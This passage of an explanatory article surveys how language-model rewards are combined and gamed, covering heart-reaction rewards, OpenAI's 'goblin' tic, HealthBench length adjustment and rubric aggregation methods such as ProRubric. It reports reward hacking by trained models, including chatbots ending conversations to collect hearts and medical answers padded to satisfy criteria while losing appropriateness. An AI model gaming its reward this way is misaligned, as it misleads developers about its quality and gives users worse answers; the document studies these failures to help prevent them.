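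The goodbyes are a clear case of gaming. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to end conversations unprompted. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on the new reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

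The researchers report visible gaming only at a weight of 0.3, because only that version produced repeated goodbyes. But more than half of the increase in goodbyes had already appeared at 0.1, so the 0.1 version may have shown the same behaviour less noticeably.

The model seems to have predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier chatbots, none trained directly for Love reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, and training on it produced more hearts. But hearts were a poor measure of whether an answer was useful. Longer answers don't explain the problem, since the average length changed by no more than 2 percent.

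The helpfulness figures come from a reward model rather than from people, and heart reactions are a different signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta didn't measure sycophancy, although the answers became noticeably more cheerful. The experiment therefore can't confirm what happened to GPT-4o, but it shows that a modest weight on users' reactions can lower scores on other rewards whose weights stay the same.

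### Goblins

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

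The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and not too serious. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times the rate per response under all the other settings together.

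Instructions to be playful could produce goblins by themselves. To check whether a reward contributed, OpenAI compared answers that the model had written to the same tasks during training, some mentioning the creatures and some not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for a Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, which would indicate how strong the incentive was.

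The extra reward for mentioning creatures works like the bonuses that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in their experiments, except that nobody at OpenAI added it on purpose. The company may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, but a model can optimise for it very narrowly, the researcher Riedl told Northeastern Global News (2026).

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The pattern among ChatGPT's users was less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart, which compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

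| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

The habit had spread beyond Nerdy, but mostly to other informal styles. A user who had asked for efficiency saw fewer goblins than before.

OpenAI thinks recycled training data helped the goblin references spread. Developers often train a model to imitate its own earlier answers. If the reward favours answers that mention goblins, more of those answers become training examples, and the model becomes more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many goblins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

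OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

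PC Gamer compares that instruction to a sticking plaster. The comparison is fair for GPT-5.5, but removing the reward and cleaning the data do address the cause in later models. OpenAI made both changes and didn't report testing either one alone. Its account therefore can't show whether removing the reward would have been enough, or whether the old examples would have sustained the habit.

### Adjusting health scores for length

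OpenAI has also corrected a bias in how it measures its models. HealthBench's emphasis on what an answer contains favours longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, therefore adjusts the scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional for length:

adjusted score = raw score − p·(L − 2000)/500

L is the length of the answer in characters, and scores run from 0 to 100. The penalty p is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. It is only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, on which recent models already score about 95. OpenAI estimated the adjustment by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points.

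For example, GPT-5.1's answers on HealthBench averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 over the baseline. The penalty is 2.99 × 2,222/500, or 13.3 points, and it lowers the score from 64.2 to 50.9. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses the same formula:

| Model | Average length | Raw HealthBench score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
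| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last, while GPT-6 Astra rises from fifth to first. On the raw scores, OpenAI's models would seem to have got worse at answering health questions since GPT-5.

GPT-5.1 comes last with any penalty above about 2.2 points, so its fall doesn't depend on the exact estimate. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5 is less secure, because it requires a penalty above about 2.7, not far below the 2.99 that OpenAI uses.

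The adjustment matters less on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI now recommends for comparing its strongest models. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers there than GPT-5.4 (3,818 characters against 3,308), and the adjustment reduced its lead from 5.3 points to 3.7. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in a comparison of five recent models, both before the adjustment (68.2) and after it (64.7).

The formula removes the average benefit of extra length, although OpenAI accepts that some longer answers are better because they contain valuable information. A longer answer scores higher only if the added text earns more points than the penalty deducts for it.

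In effect, length becomes another criterion with a negative weight in the weighted sum. Cutting 500 characters from an answer raises its adjusted HealthBench score whenever the cut text added less than 2.99 points, even if that text was a useful warning. Taken literally, the formula gives a blank answer 12 points.

According to OpenAI, models don't see the details of the length penalty in their prompts, so they can't shorten an answer to suit the test. A developer who chose between versions of a model by their adjusted scores would still favour those that write shorter answers. Answers from OpenAI's models on HealthBench have become much shorter since GPT-5.1, but the published scores can't show why, because they compare finished models that differ in many other ways.

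## Adding scores, multiplying them, or requiring several at once

With a length penalty, a high score on one criterion can still offset a low score on another, because the total is still a weighted sum. To limit this compensation, a designer has to change how the scores are combined.

### Four drafts under different rules

Suppose that a judge scores four drafts from 0 to 1 on accuracy, completeness and concision, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last five columns combine the same scores in different ways:

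| Draft | Accuracy | Completeness | Concision | Sum | Product | Minimum | Veto | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

- The weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. B gets 0.9^0.5 × 0.6^0.3 × 0.25^0.2.
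- The minimum is the lowest of the three scores and ignores the weights.
- The veto gives zero to any draft with accuracy below 0.8 and otherwise keeps the weighted sum.
- The joint requirement gives 1 if every score is at least 0.5, and otherwise 0.

Draft A wins under the sum, although it is the least accurate. D wins under the product, C under the minimum and B under the veto. The joint requirement doesn't distinguish C from D.

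Multiplying scores still lets high ones offset low ones, but it penalises a low score more heavily than adding does. Raising A's accuracy from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.075 to its product, while raising B's from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.033. Under the sum, each change adds 0.05. A score of zero on any criterion makes the whole product zero. Under the minimum, only the weakest criterion counts, so a writer gains nothing by improving any other. With yes-or-no criteria, the product and the minimum both require every criterion to be met.

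A single holistic judgement has no column because no formula produces it. For example, Gunjal and colleagues had a judge read the whole rubric and then give an overall rating. They call this implicit aggregation, and a calculated total explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation differs from the holistic scoring in Chen and colleagues' survey, where the judge doesn't break quality down into criteria.

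### Trade-offs that a sum can't reach

In the earlier list of five prompts, the one that asked for the answer and then the evidence didn't win at any weights, although no other prompt beat it on both accuracy and concision. A graph of accuracy against concision shows why. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the winner is the last point the line touches as it moves outwards. With the right weights, that can be any point on a frontier that bulges outwards, but if the frontier has a dent (mathematicians call it non-convex), the line always leaves the dent before it leaves one of the ends, so a prompt in the dent can't win.

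Take two invented frontiers, where x is accuracy and y is concision. The curve x² + y² = 1 bulges outwards, and √x + √y = 1 bends inwards. The table gives the accuracy and concision of the best answer just below and just above equal weights:

| Weight on accuracy | Sum, outward curve | Sum, inward curve | Product, inward curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.69, 0.72 | 0, 1 | 0.24, 0.26 |
| 0.51 | 0.72, 0.69 | 1, 0 | 0.26, 0.24 |

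On the inward curve, changing the weight by 0.02 can move the sum's best answer from one extreme to the other. At equal weights, the balanced answer, which scores 0.25 on each criterion, has a total of only 0.25, while both extremes have 0.5. The weighted product can reach balanced answers. If w is the weight on accuracy, the product's best answer is at x = w² and y = (1 − w)², so a small change in the weight moves the answer only slightly.

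Training changes a policy gradually, so it may not jump at exactly the weight where the optimum does. Averages can also hide the problem, because a policy that gives each extreme half the time averages 0.5 on both criteria even though no user gets a balanced answer.

### Multiplying rewards

OpenAI has used a product to train a major commercial model. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for safety-related prompts, which the company used for GPT-5:

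reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. An answer that severely violates OpenAI's safety policy gets a safety score of 0, so multiplying the two scores gives 0 however helpful the answer is. An equally weighted sum would give a fully helpful but completely unsafe answer half the maximum.

If a refusal counted as completely unhelpful, multiplying the scores this way would give it zero, the same as a dangerous answer, and training would not favour the refusal. OpenAI's helpfulness score therefore also gives credit for explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

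Multiplying the scores is stricter than adding them, but it rules out an answer only when one of the scores is zero. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a fully safe answer that is half as helpful. A borderline violation can still raise the policy's reward if it makes the answer helpful enough.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse unsafe requests and one trained with the new method, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends, and about equally safe answers to other requests. It was also more helpful. But the new method changed the example answers used in training as well as the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much multiplying the scores contributed.

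Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use probability theory to derive a way of combining scores by multiplication. Their reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds that people would prefer one to the other. For each quality, they choose a reference answer that is good enough, calculate the probability p that people would prefer the new answer to it, and use log p as the reward.

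Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. The total is therefore the log-probability that the answer is good enough on every quality, as long as the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given answer.

Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. The raw scores are log-odds, which keep growing as a probability approaches 1, so both answers total about 4.4. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, which puts the answer that does well on both criteria clearly ahead.

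The logarithm also makes the reward level off once an answer is good enough. At one setting of the penalty for drift, going from a probability of 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer about ten times as likely after training on raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with the transformation. A policy therefore gains little by further improving a quality it has already achieved. In tests on a small PaLM 2 model, the transformation gave better results at every penalty strength, according to a separate judge. The model trained on the plain sum usually got worse on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

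Some statistical methods still let success on one criterion make up for failure on another. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality, much as exam designers estimate ability from right and wrong answers. A network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. In the standard two-parameter version of this model, the verdicts affect the estimate only through a weighted sum, and each criterion's weight is its sharpness. If the judge checks every criterion, the method ranks answers as a weighted sum would and differs only in how it sets the weights.

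### Vetoes and prerequisites

Some rubrics describe a criterion as mandatory, but their scoring formula doesn't enforce it. In the instructions for their rubric-writing model, Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but under a weighted sum the omission only lowers the score.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the veto directly, setting the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. The reward is also zero if the model gets stuck in a repetition loop or mixes languages. Otherwise, it is the usual weighted sum. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a veto for faults, so one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the rubric and the final answer.

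A veto can cancel too much. An answer that names the wrong drug should lose credit for the dose, but perhaps not for telling the user to call an ambulance. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, handle such cases with a graph that records which criteria depend on which. A language model draws the graph for each question before training. If one criterion depends on another, the adjusted score is

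adjusted score = p·(q + (1 − q)·λ)

Here p is the judge's probability that the dependent criterion holds, q is the probability that its prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. They set it to 0 when a criterion applies only in certain situations, such as a penalty for omitting a medical caveat from an answer that gives medical advice.

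Suppose the judge gives a 90 percent probability that the dose is right but only a 10 percent probability that the drug is. If getting the drug right is a strong prerequisite for the dose, the dose's score falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. Hard gating, which treats every prerequisite as a yes or no, would reduce it to 0.

Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each rule and tested it on medical, writing and legal questions:

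| Aggregation | HealthBench (500 cases) | WritingBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Soft prerequisites | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

Hard gating did worse than the sum on all three, and the same happened with a Llama model. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred soft prerequisites to the sum 73 percent of the time, excluding ties. Randomly rewired dependencies scored 55.8 on HealthBench, below the sum, so it matters which dependencies the graph contains.

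The researchers suspect that hard gating discards valid credit when the judge makes mistakes, because one wrong "no" on a prerequisite removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. In hand-labelled cases, hard gating kept 23 percent of the legitimate credit for dependent criteria, compared with 65 percent for soft prerequisites.

A joint requirement has the same weakness. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5 percent of the criteria an answer meets. Under a sum, a perfect answer loses 5 percent of its points on average. If eight criteria must all hold, the judge rejects a perfect answer 34 percent of the time. But a joint requirement also reduces undeserved credit, because an answer that misses one of the eight can pass only if the judge wrongly passes it on that criterion and also passes it on all the others. Joint requirements therefore suit lenient judges better than harsh ones.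 The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with were lenient in that they gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit.

A simpler option is to write each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it and keep the ordinary sum. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average over both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for soft prerequisites.

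### What a joint requirement rewards

Let p1 be the probability that a policy's answer meets the first criterion, and so on. Under a weighted sum, the expected score is

(w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn) / W

where W is the total weight. Raising p1 by 0.1 always adds 0.1·w1/W, whatever happens to the other criteria.

Now suppose that all n criteria form one group that earns its combined weight only if every criterion holds. If the criteria hold independently, the group's expected contribution is

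(w1 + ... + wn)/W · p1·p2·...·pn

When all n criteria are required at once, the slope of the expected score with respect to p1 is (w1 + ... + wn)/W · p2·...·pn. Meeting the first criterion raises the score only when the answer also meets all the others. If the answer never meets one of the others, meeting an easy criterion adds nothing to it.

Take a group of four equally weighted criteria that makes up the whole rubric. The policy meets three of them 90 percent of the time and the hard one 10 percent of the time:

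| Increase in expected score when one probability rises by 0.1 | Easy criterion | Hard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Joint requirement | 0.008 | 0.073 |

The joint requirement makes progress on the hard criterion nine times as valuable as the same progress on an easy one. In terms of the effort models, it raises the return on the work an optimiser would otherwise skip.

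But the same formula shows that if a group has two hard criteria, each met 10 percent of the time, progress on either is worth little until the other improves. Answers may almost never pass larger groups of criteria. If a policy meets each of eight criteria 70 percent of the time, independently, only 5.8 percent of its answers meet them all. In a GRPO group of eight answers, all eight answers then fail 62 percent of the time, and their identical scores give the policy nothing to learn from. Dividing a rubric into several smaller groups of criteria makes such ties less common but lets a good result in one group make up for failure in another.

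### The ProRubric experiment

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests whether the weighted sum is what makes trained models worse. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, keeping the weighted sum in some runs and changing the aggregation in others. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results.

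The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which are for judging whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. One requires an emergency referral to be clear and not lost in a long text. The researchers didn't use the physicians' criteria in training.

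The ProRubric method has a language model sort a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short paragraph. The judge passes or fails the answer on each paragraph as a whole, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail that group regardless of what else it contains. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

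The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
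| One holistic rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the sum gave a 10,890-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both.

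The most informative comparison grouped the original criteria without rewording them. This recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, about a third of the loss, and also raised coverage. A holistic rating recovered slightly more. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 29.5 with summed scores, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with a holistic rating.

These results don't show that the strict joint requirement is what helps. ProRubric did about as well when the judge gave partial credit for each group, and a holistic rating has no strict requirement. In all the successful versions, the judge never scores a criterion alone and adds that score to the total. The failure clauses seem to add 2.3 points, but separate runs of ProRubric differed by more than that.

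Putting all the criteria into a single group preserved appropriateness but lowered coverage. With this setup, all the answers received the same reward in 63 to 66 percent of the sampled groups of answers, so most of those groups provided no training signal.

Limiting length didn't help, although the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. When scores were summed, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored most of the lost appropriateness, bringing it to 49.3, but limited coverage to 28.4. ProRubric with a weaker penalty gave 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. A developer who cares more about appropriateness than coverage might prefer this last version to any in the table.

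### Where ProRubric falls short

Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored 17.3 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the fact that scores are still added across groups. A policy can no longer easily gain reward by meeting single criteria, but it can still gain more by adding material for another group.

Training the same model to imitate published answers, each with the highest rubric score among six candidates, was simpler and did better in medicine. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and had about the same coverage as ProRubric. Selecting answers with a rubric therefore did no visible harm on these two measures. But the model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark without a rubric, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

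The measured damage depends on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points under the sum instead of 28.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but it does worse on complex responses. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the sum-trained one in 66 percent of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 percent. When the untrained model was compared with ProRubric, the figures were 33 and 80 percent, so the two judges disagree about whether ProRubric was an improvement.

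The researchers also trained models for three other subjects. They scored these answers on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids padding, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model:

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
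| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Performance on writing improved even when the criterion scores were added, and the researchers don't know why. In science, grouping the original criteria, using a holistic rating and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, so changing how the scores were combined was not enough on its own. Science rubrics have about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects. Many of the science criteria ask for a derivation, so a policy can't satisfy them just by mentioning a term.

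Fewer details can also be a disadvantage. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the sum 62.9.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in medicine and suggested that rubrics list too many things to include and too few to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal to adding up the scores, and its abstract even says that the medical criteria are not responsible.

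The grouping experiment kept the criteria the same, so it is good evidence that adding the scores causes some of the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues had only correlational evidence and suggested trying reweighting and new negative criteria next.

But another result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports their explanation. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added to every rubric a criterion for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

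The two changes seem to correct partly separate faults, and together they recover about 60 percent of the loss. The new criterion had an advantage, though, because it rewards nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so a policy trained on it is trained on something close to the test.

ProRubric also changes more than the aggregation. Its failure clauses can forbid things that no original criterion mentions, such as delaying urgent care, so they partly fill the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. A judge who gives a holistic rating can likewise penalise faults that aren't on the list. Only grouping the original criteria isolates the effect of aggregation, and it leaves about two thirds of the loss unexplained.

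### Why new weights helped in one study and not the other

The null result for reweighting seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose pairwise weights produced better chat models than equal weights did. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Yang and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Real chatbot conversations | Medical questions |
| Starting point | Equal weights | RubricHub's own weights |
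| New weights | Pairwise comparisons for each question | One rule for all questions |
| Measure of success | General chat benchmarks | Physicians' criteria not used in training |

The rule in the medical study tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave a weight of −1 to criteria that called for needless tests. Critical criteria were 13.5 percent of the total, so if all the weights had started equal, the rule would have raised their share of the available points to about 38 percent. The policy could still earn most of its score from other criteria, and no weight can reward directness if the rubric has no criterion for it. The experiment therefore rules out only one plausible set of weights.

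Yang and colleagues didn't test their models on criteria like the physicians', so their gains don't show that better weights would have prevented the medical decline. They also warn that in fields such as healthcare, a language model may lack the knowledge needed to identify which criteria matter most.

Their training questions were probably also more forgiving, since judges working without a rubric in the ProRubric study preferred the sum-trained model in dialogue but not in medicine. Where a weighted sum already improves answers overall, better weights can improve them further, but in medicine the new weights left the sum's main fault in place.

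## Changing the weights during optimisation

The experiments described so far kept each criterion's weight fixed during training, while the answers kept changing. A policy soon learns easy requirements, such as staying under a length limit, and these then stop affecting which answer wins. The criteria on which answers still differ may be hard and important, trivial, or ones on which the judge gives undeserved credit, and whoever set the weights couldn't know in advance which would be left.

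A policy can also develop faults, such as self-praise, that the rubric's writers did not expect. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from earlier research that developers must check a reward on the answers the policy currently writes. A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may still fail to tell the new ones apart.

### Weights that follow learning progress

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two rules for adjusting rewards during training. They tested both mainly with Qwen3-8B on maths problems, using yes-or-no rewards for a correct answer, concision and clear step-by-step working.

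The simpler rule starts from weights chosen by a person. After each training step, the researchers test the model on a validation set and compare its average scores with the Pareto front of earlier versions. They calculate how much the new version adds to the front's hypervolume, which with two criteria is the area of score combinations that some version matches or beats. They then multiply every reward in the next step by

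0.5 + 1.5·tanh(added hypervolume)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the multiplier lies between 0.5 and 2. Suppose the only earlier version scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for concision, an area of 0.32. A new version that scores 0.6 and 0.7 adds 0.18 to the area, which gives a multiplier of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for a version that adds no area.

This rule doesn't change the criteria's relative weights, because every criterion gets the same multiplier. Under GRPO, the multiplier cancels out when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the totals, unless training adds something else to the reward, such as a drift penalty. With REINFORCE, an older training algorithm, the rule raised accuracy from 78.9 to 80.5 percent when the weights favoured accuracy, but lowered it from 79.8 to 78.8 percent when the weights were equal.

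The second rule does change the balance. For each criterion, it calculates a gradient g, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that criterion's reward fastest. The criterion's influence I is the inner product of its own gradient with the sum of all the gradients. The update is

new weight = old weight · exp(c·I), divided by the total of the new weights

where c sets the size of the step. Here is one update for an imaginary model with only two parameters, with c at 0.1:

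| | Accuracy | Clarity | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Influence | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Old weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New weight | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Concision loses weight even though the model could still improve on it, because its gradient conflicts with the gradient for clarity. The rule gives more weight to criteria whose gradients are still steep and align with those of the other criteria, so near-duplicate criteria would raise each other's weights.

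In the experiment, the weight on concision quickly fell from a third to about 0.2. Most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept rising. Answers were still shorter than with equal weights:

| Algorithm | Weights | Correct | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
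| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Equal | 82.0% | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

Each figure is an average over the Pareto front of versions saved during training. The gain under GRPO is less certain than it looks. Lu and colleagues tested the simpler rule with the same model and problems but different training settings, and in those tests fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each other criterion gave practically the same result, with 83.7 percent accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. The gradient rule may still save a developer from searching for such weights. Lu and colleagues report limited gains for two models that became less accurate when their answers got shorter.

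Simple rules checked the answers in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence about gaming a language-model judge. With such a judge, a loophole that the policy had just begun to exploit could produce a steep gradient, and the update would increase the weight of the criterion being exploited. Nobody chooses the trade-off in advance under the gradient rule, but a developer still has to pick one version from the front.

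### Floors instead of fixed weights

Constrained optimisation changes a weight only to keep a criterion above a chosen minimum. The designer divides the criteria into ordinary ones, which have fixed weights, and required ones, which have floors. As *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out, each required criterion gets a multiplier λ in place of a weight, and training maximises the combined sum. With η as the step size, the multiplier changes as follows:

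new λ = max(0, λ + η·(floor − average score))

For example, let accuracy have a floor of 0.80, with η at 5 and λ starting at 0:

| Round | Average accuracy | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.79 | +0.05 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.20 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.86 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Accuracy passes its floor in round 4, but the multiplier is still well above zero a round later. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that training can concentrate on the other criteria as the multiplier falls. If the policy can't reach the floor, the multiplier keeps growing until that criterion dominates the others.

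A well-known version, Safe RLHF, trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average predicted harm score below a limit (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). This limit is weaker than a veto because many harmless answers can make up for a few dangerous ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that the multiplier method guarantees only that the constraint holds on average, and that developers can't average the parameters of large models to benefit from this guarantee. It instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while expected harm exceeds the limit.

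A floor applies to the judge's score for a criterion, so it prevents neglect only to the extent that the score is accurate. If the judge gives higher safety scores to text with stock disclaimers, the policy can meet a safety floor by adding them. The floor does limit this, because the reward for more disclaimers shrinks once the score is high enough.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes another variant, which uses the same mechanism to stop gaming. The developer first trains on the reward without restraint and compares the results with a more trusted reward model to find the proxy point, a critical value of the reward. In the real run, the multiplier pushes the score up to that value and can turn negative if the score goes past it. The developer therefore needs a trusted measure before training starts.

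With floors, the designer still decides the trade-off, but it is easier to discuss. A doctor can more easily say how accurate answers must be than how many points of concision a point of accuracy is worth.

### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout makes each criterion's reward unreliable without changing the weights. At every training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues leave out a random share of each question's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculate the score from the rest. They score all sixteen answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison is fair. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

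On average, hiding criteria at random only scales down the differences between answers, but it also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion independently has an even chance of being hidden, both have an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only one time in sixteen. A policy should therefore gain less reliably from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a generally better answer.

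The table shows average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on benchmark questions late in training, between steps 400 and 600. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the independent one:

| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine, training judge | Medicine, independent judge | Science, training judge | Science, independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 28.2 | 87.6 | 50.4 |
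| About 30% | 67.9 | 29.2 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 68.5 | 30.1 | 86.9 | 57.4 |

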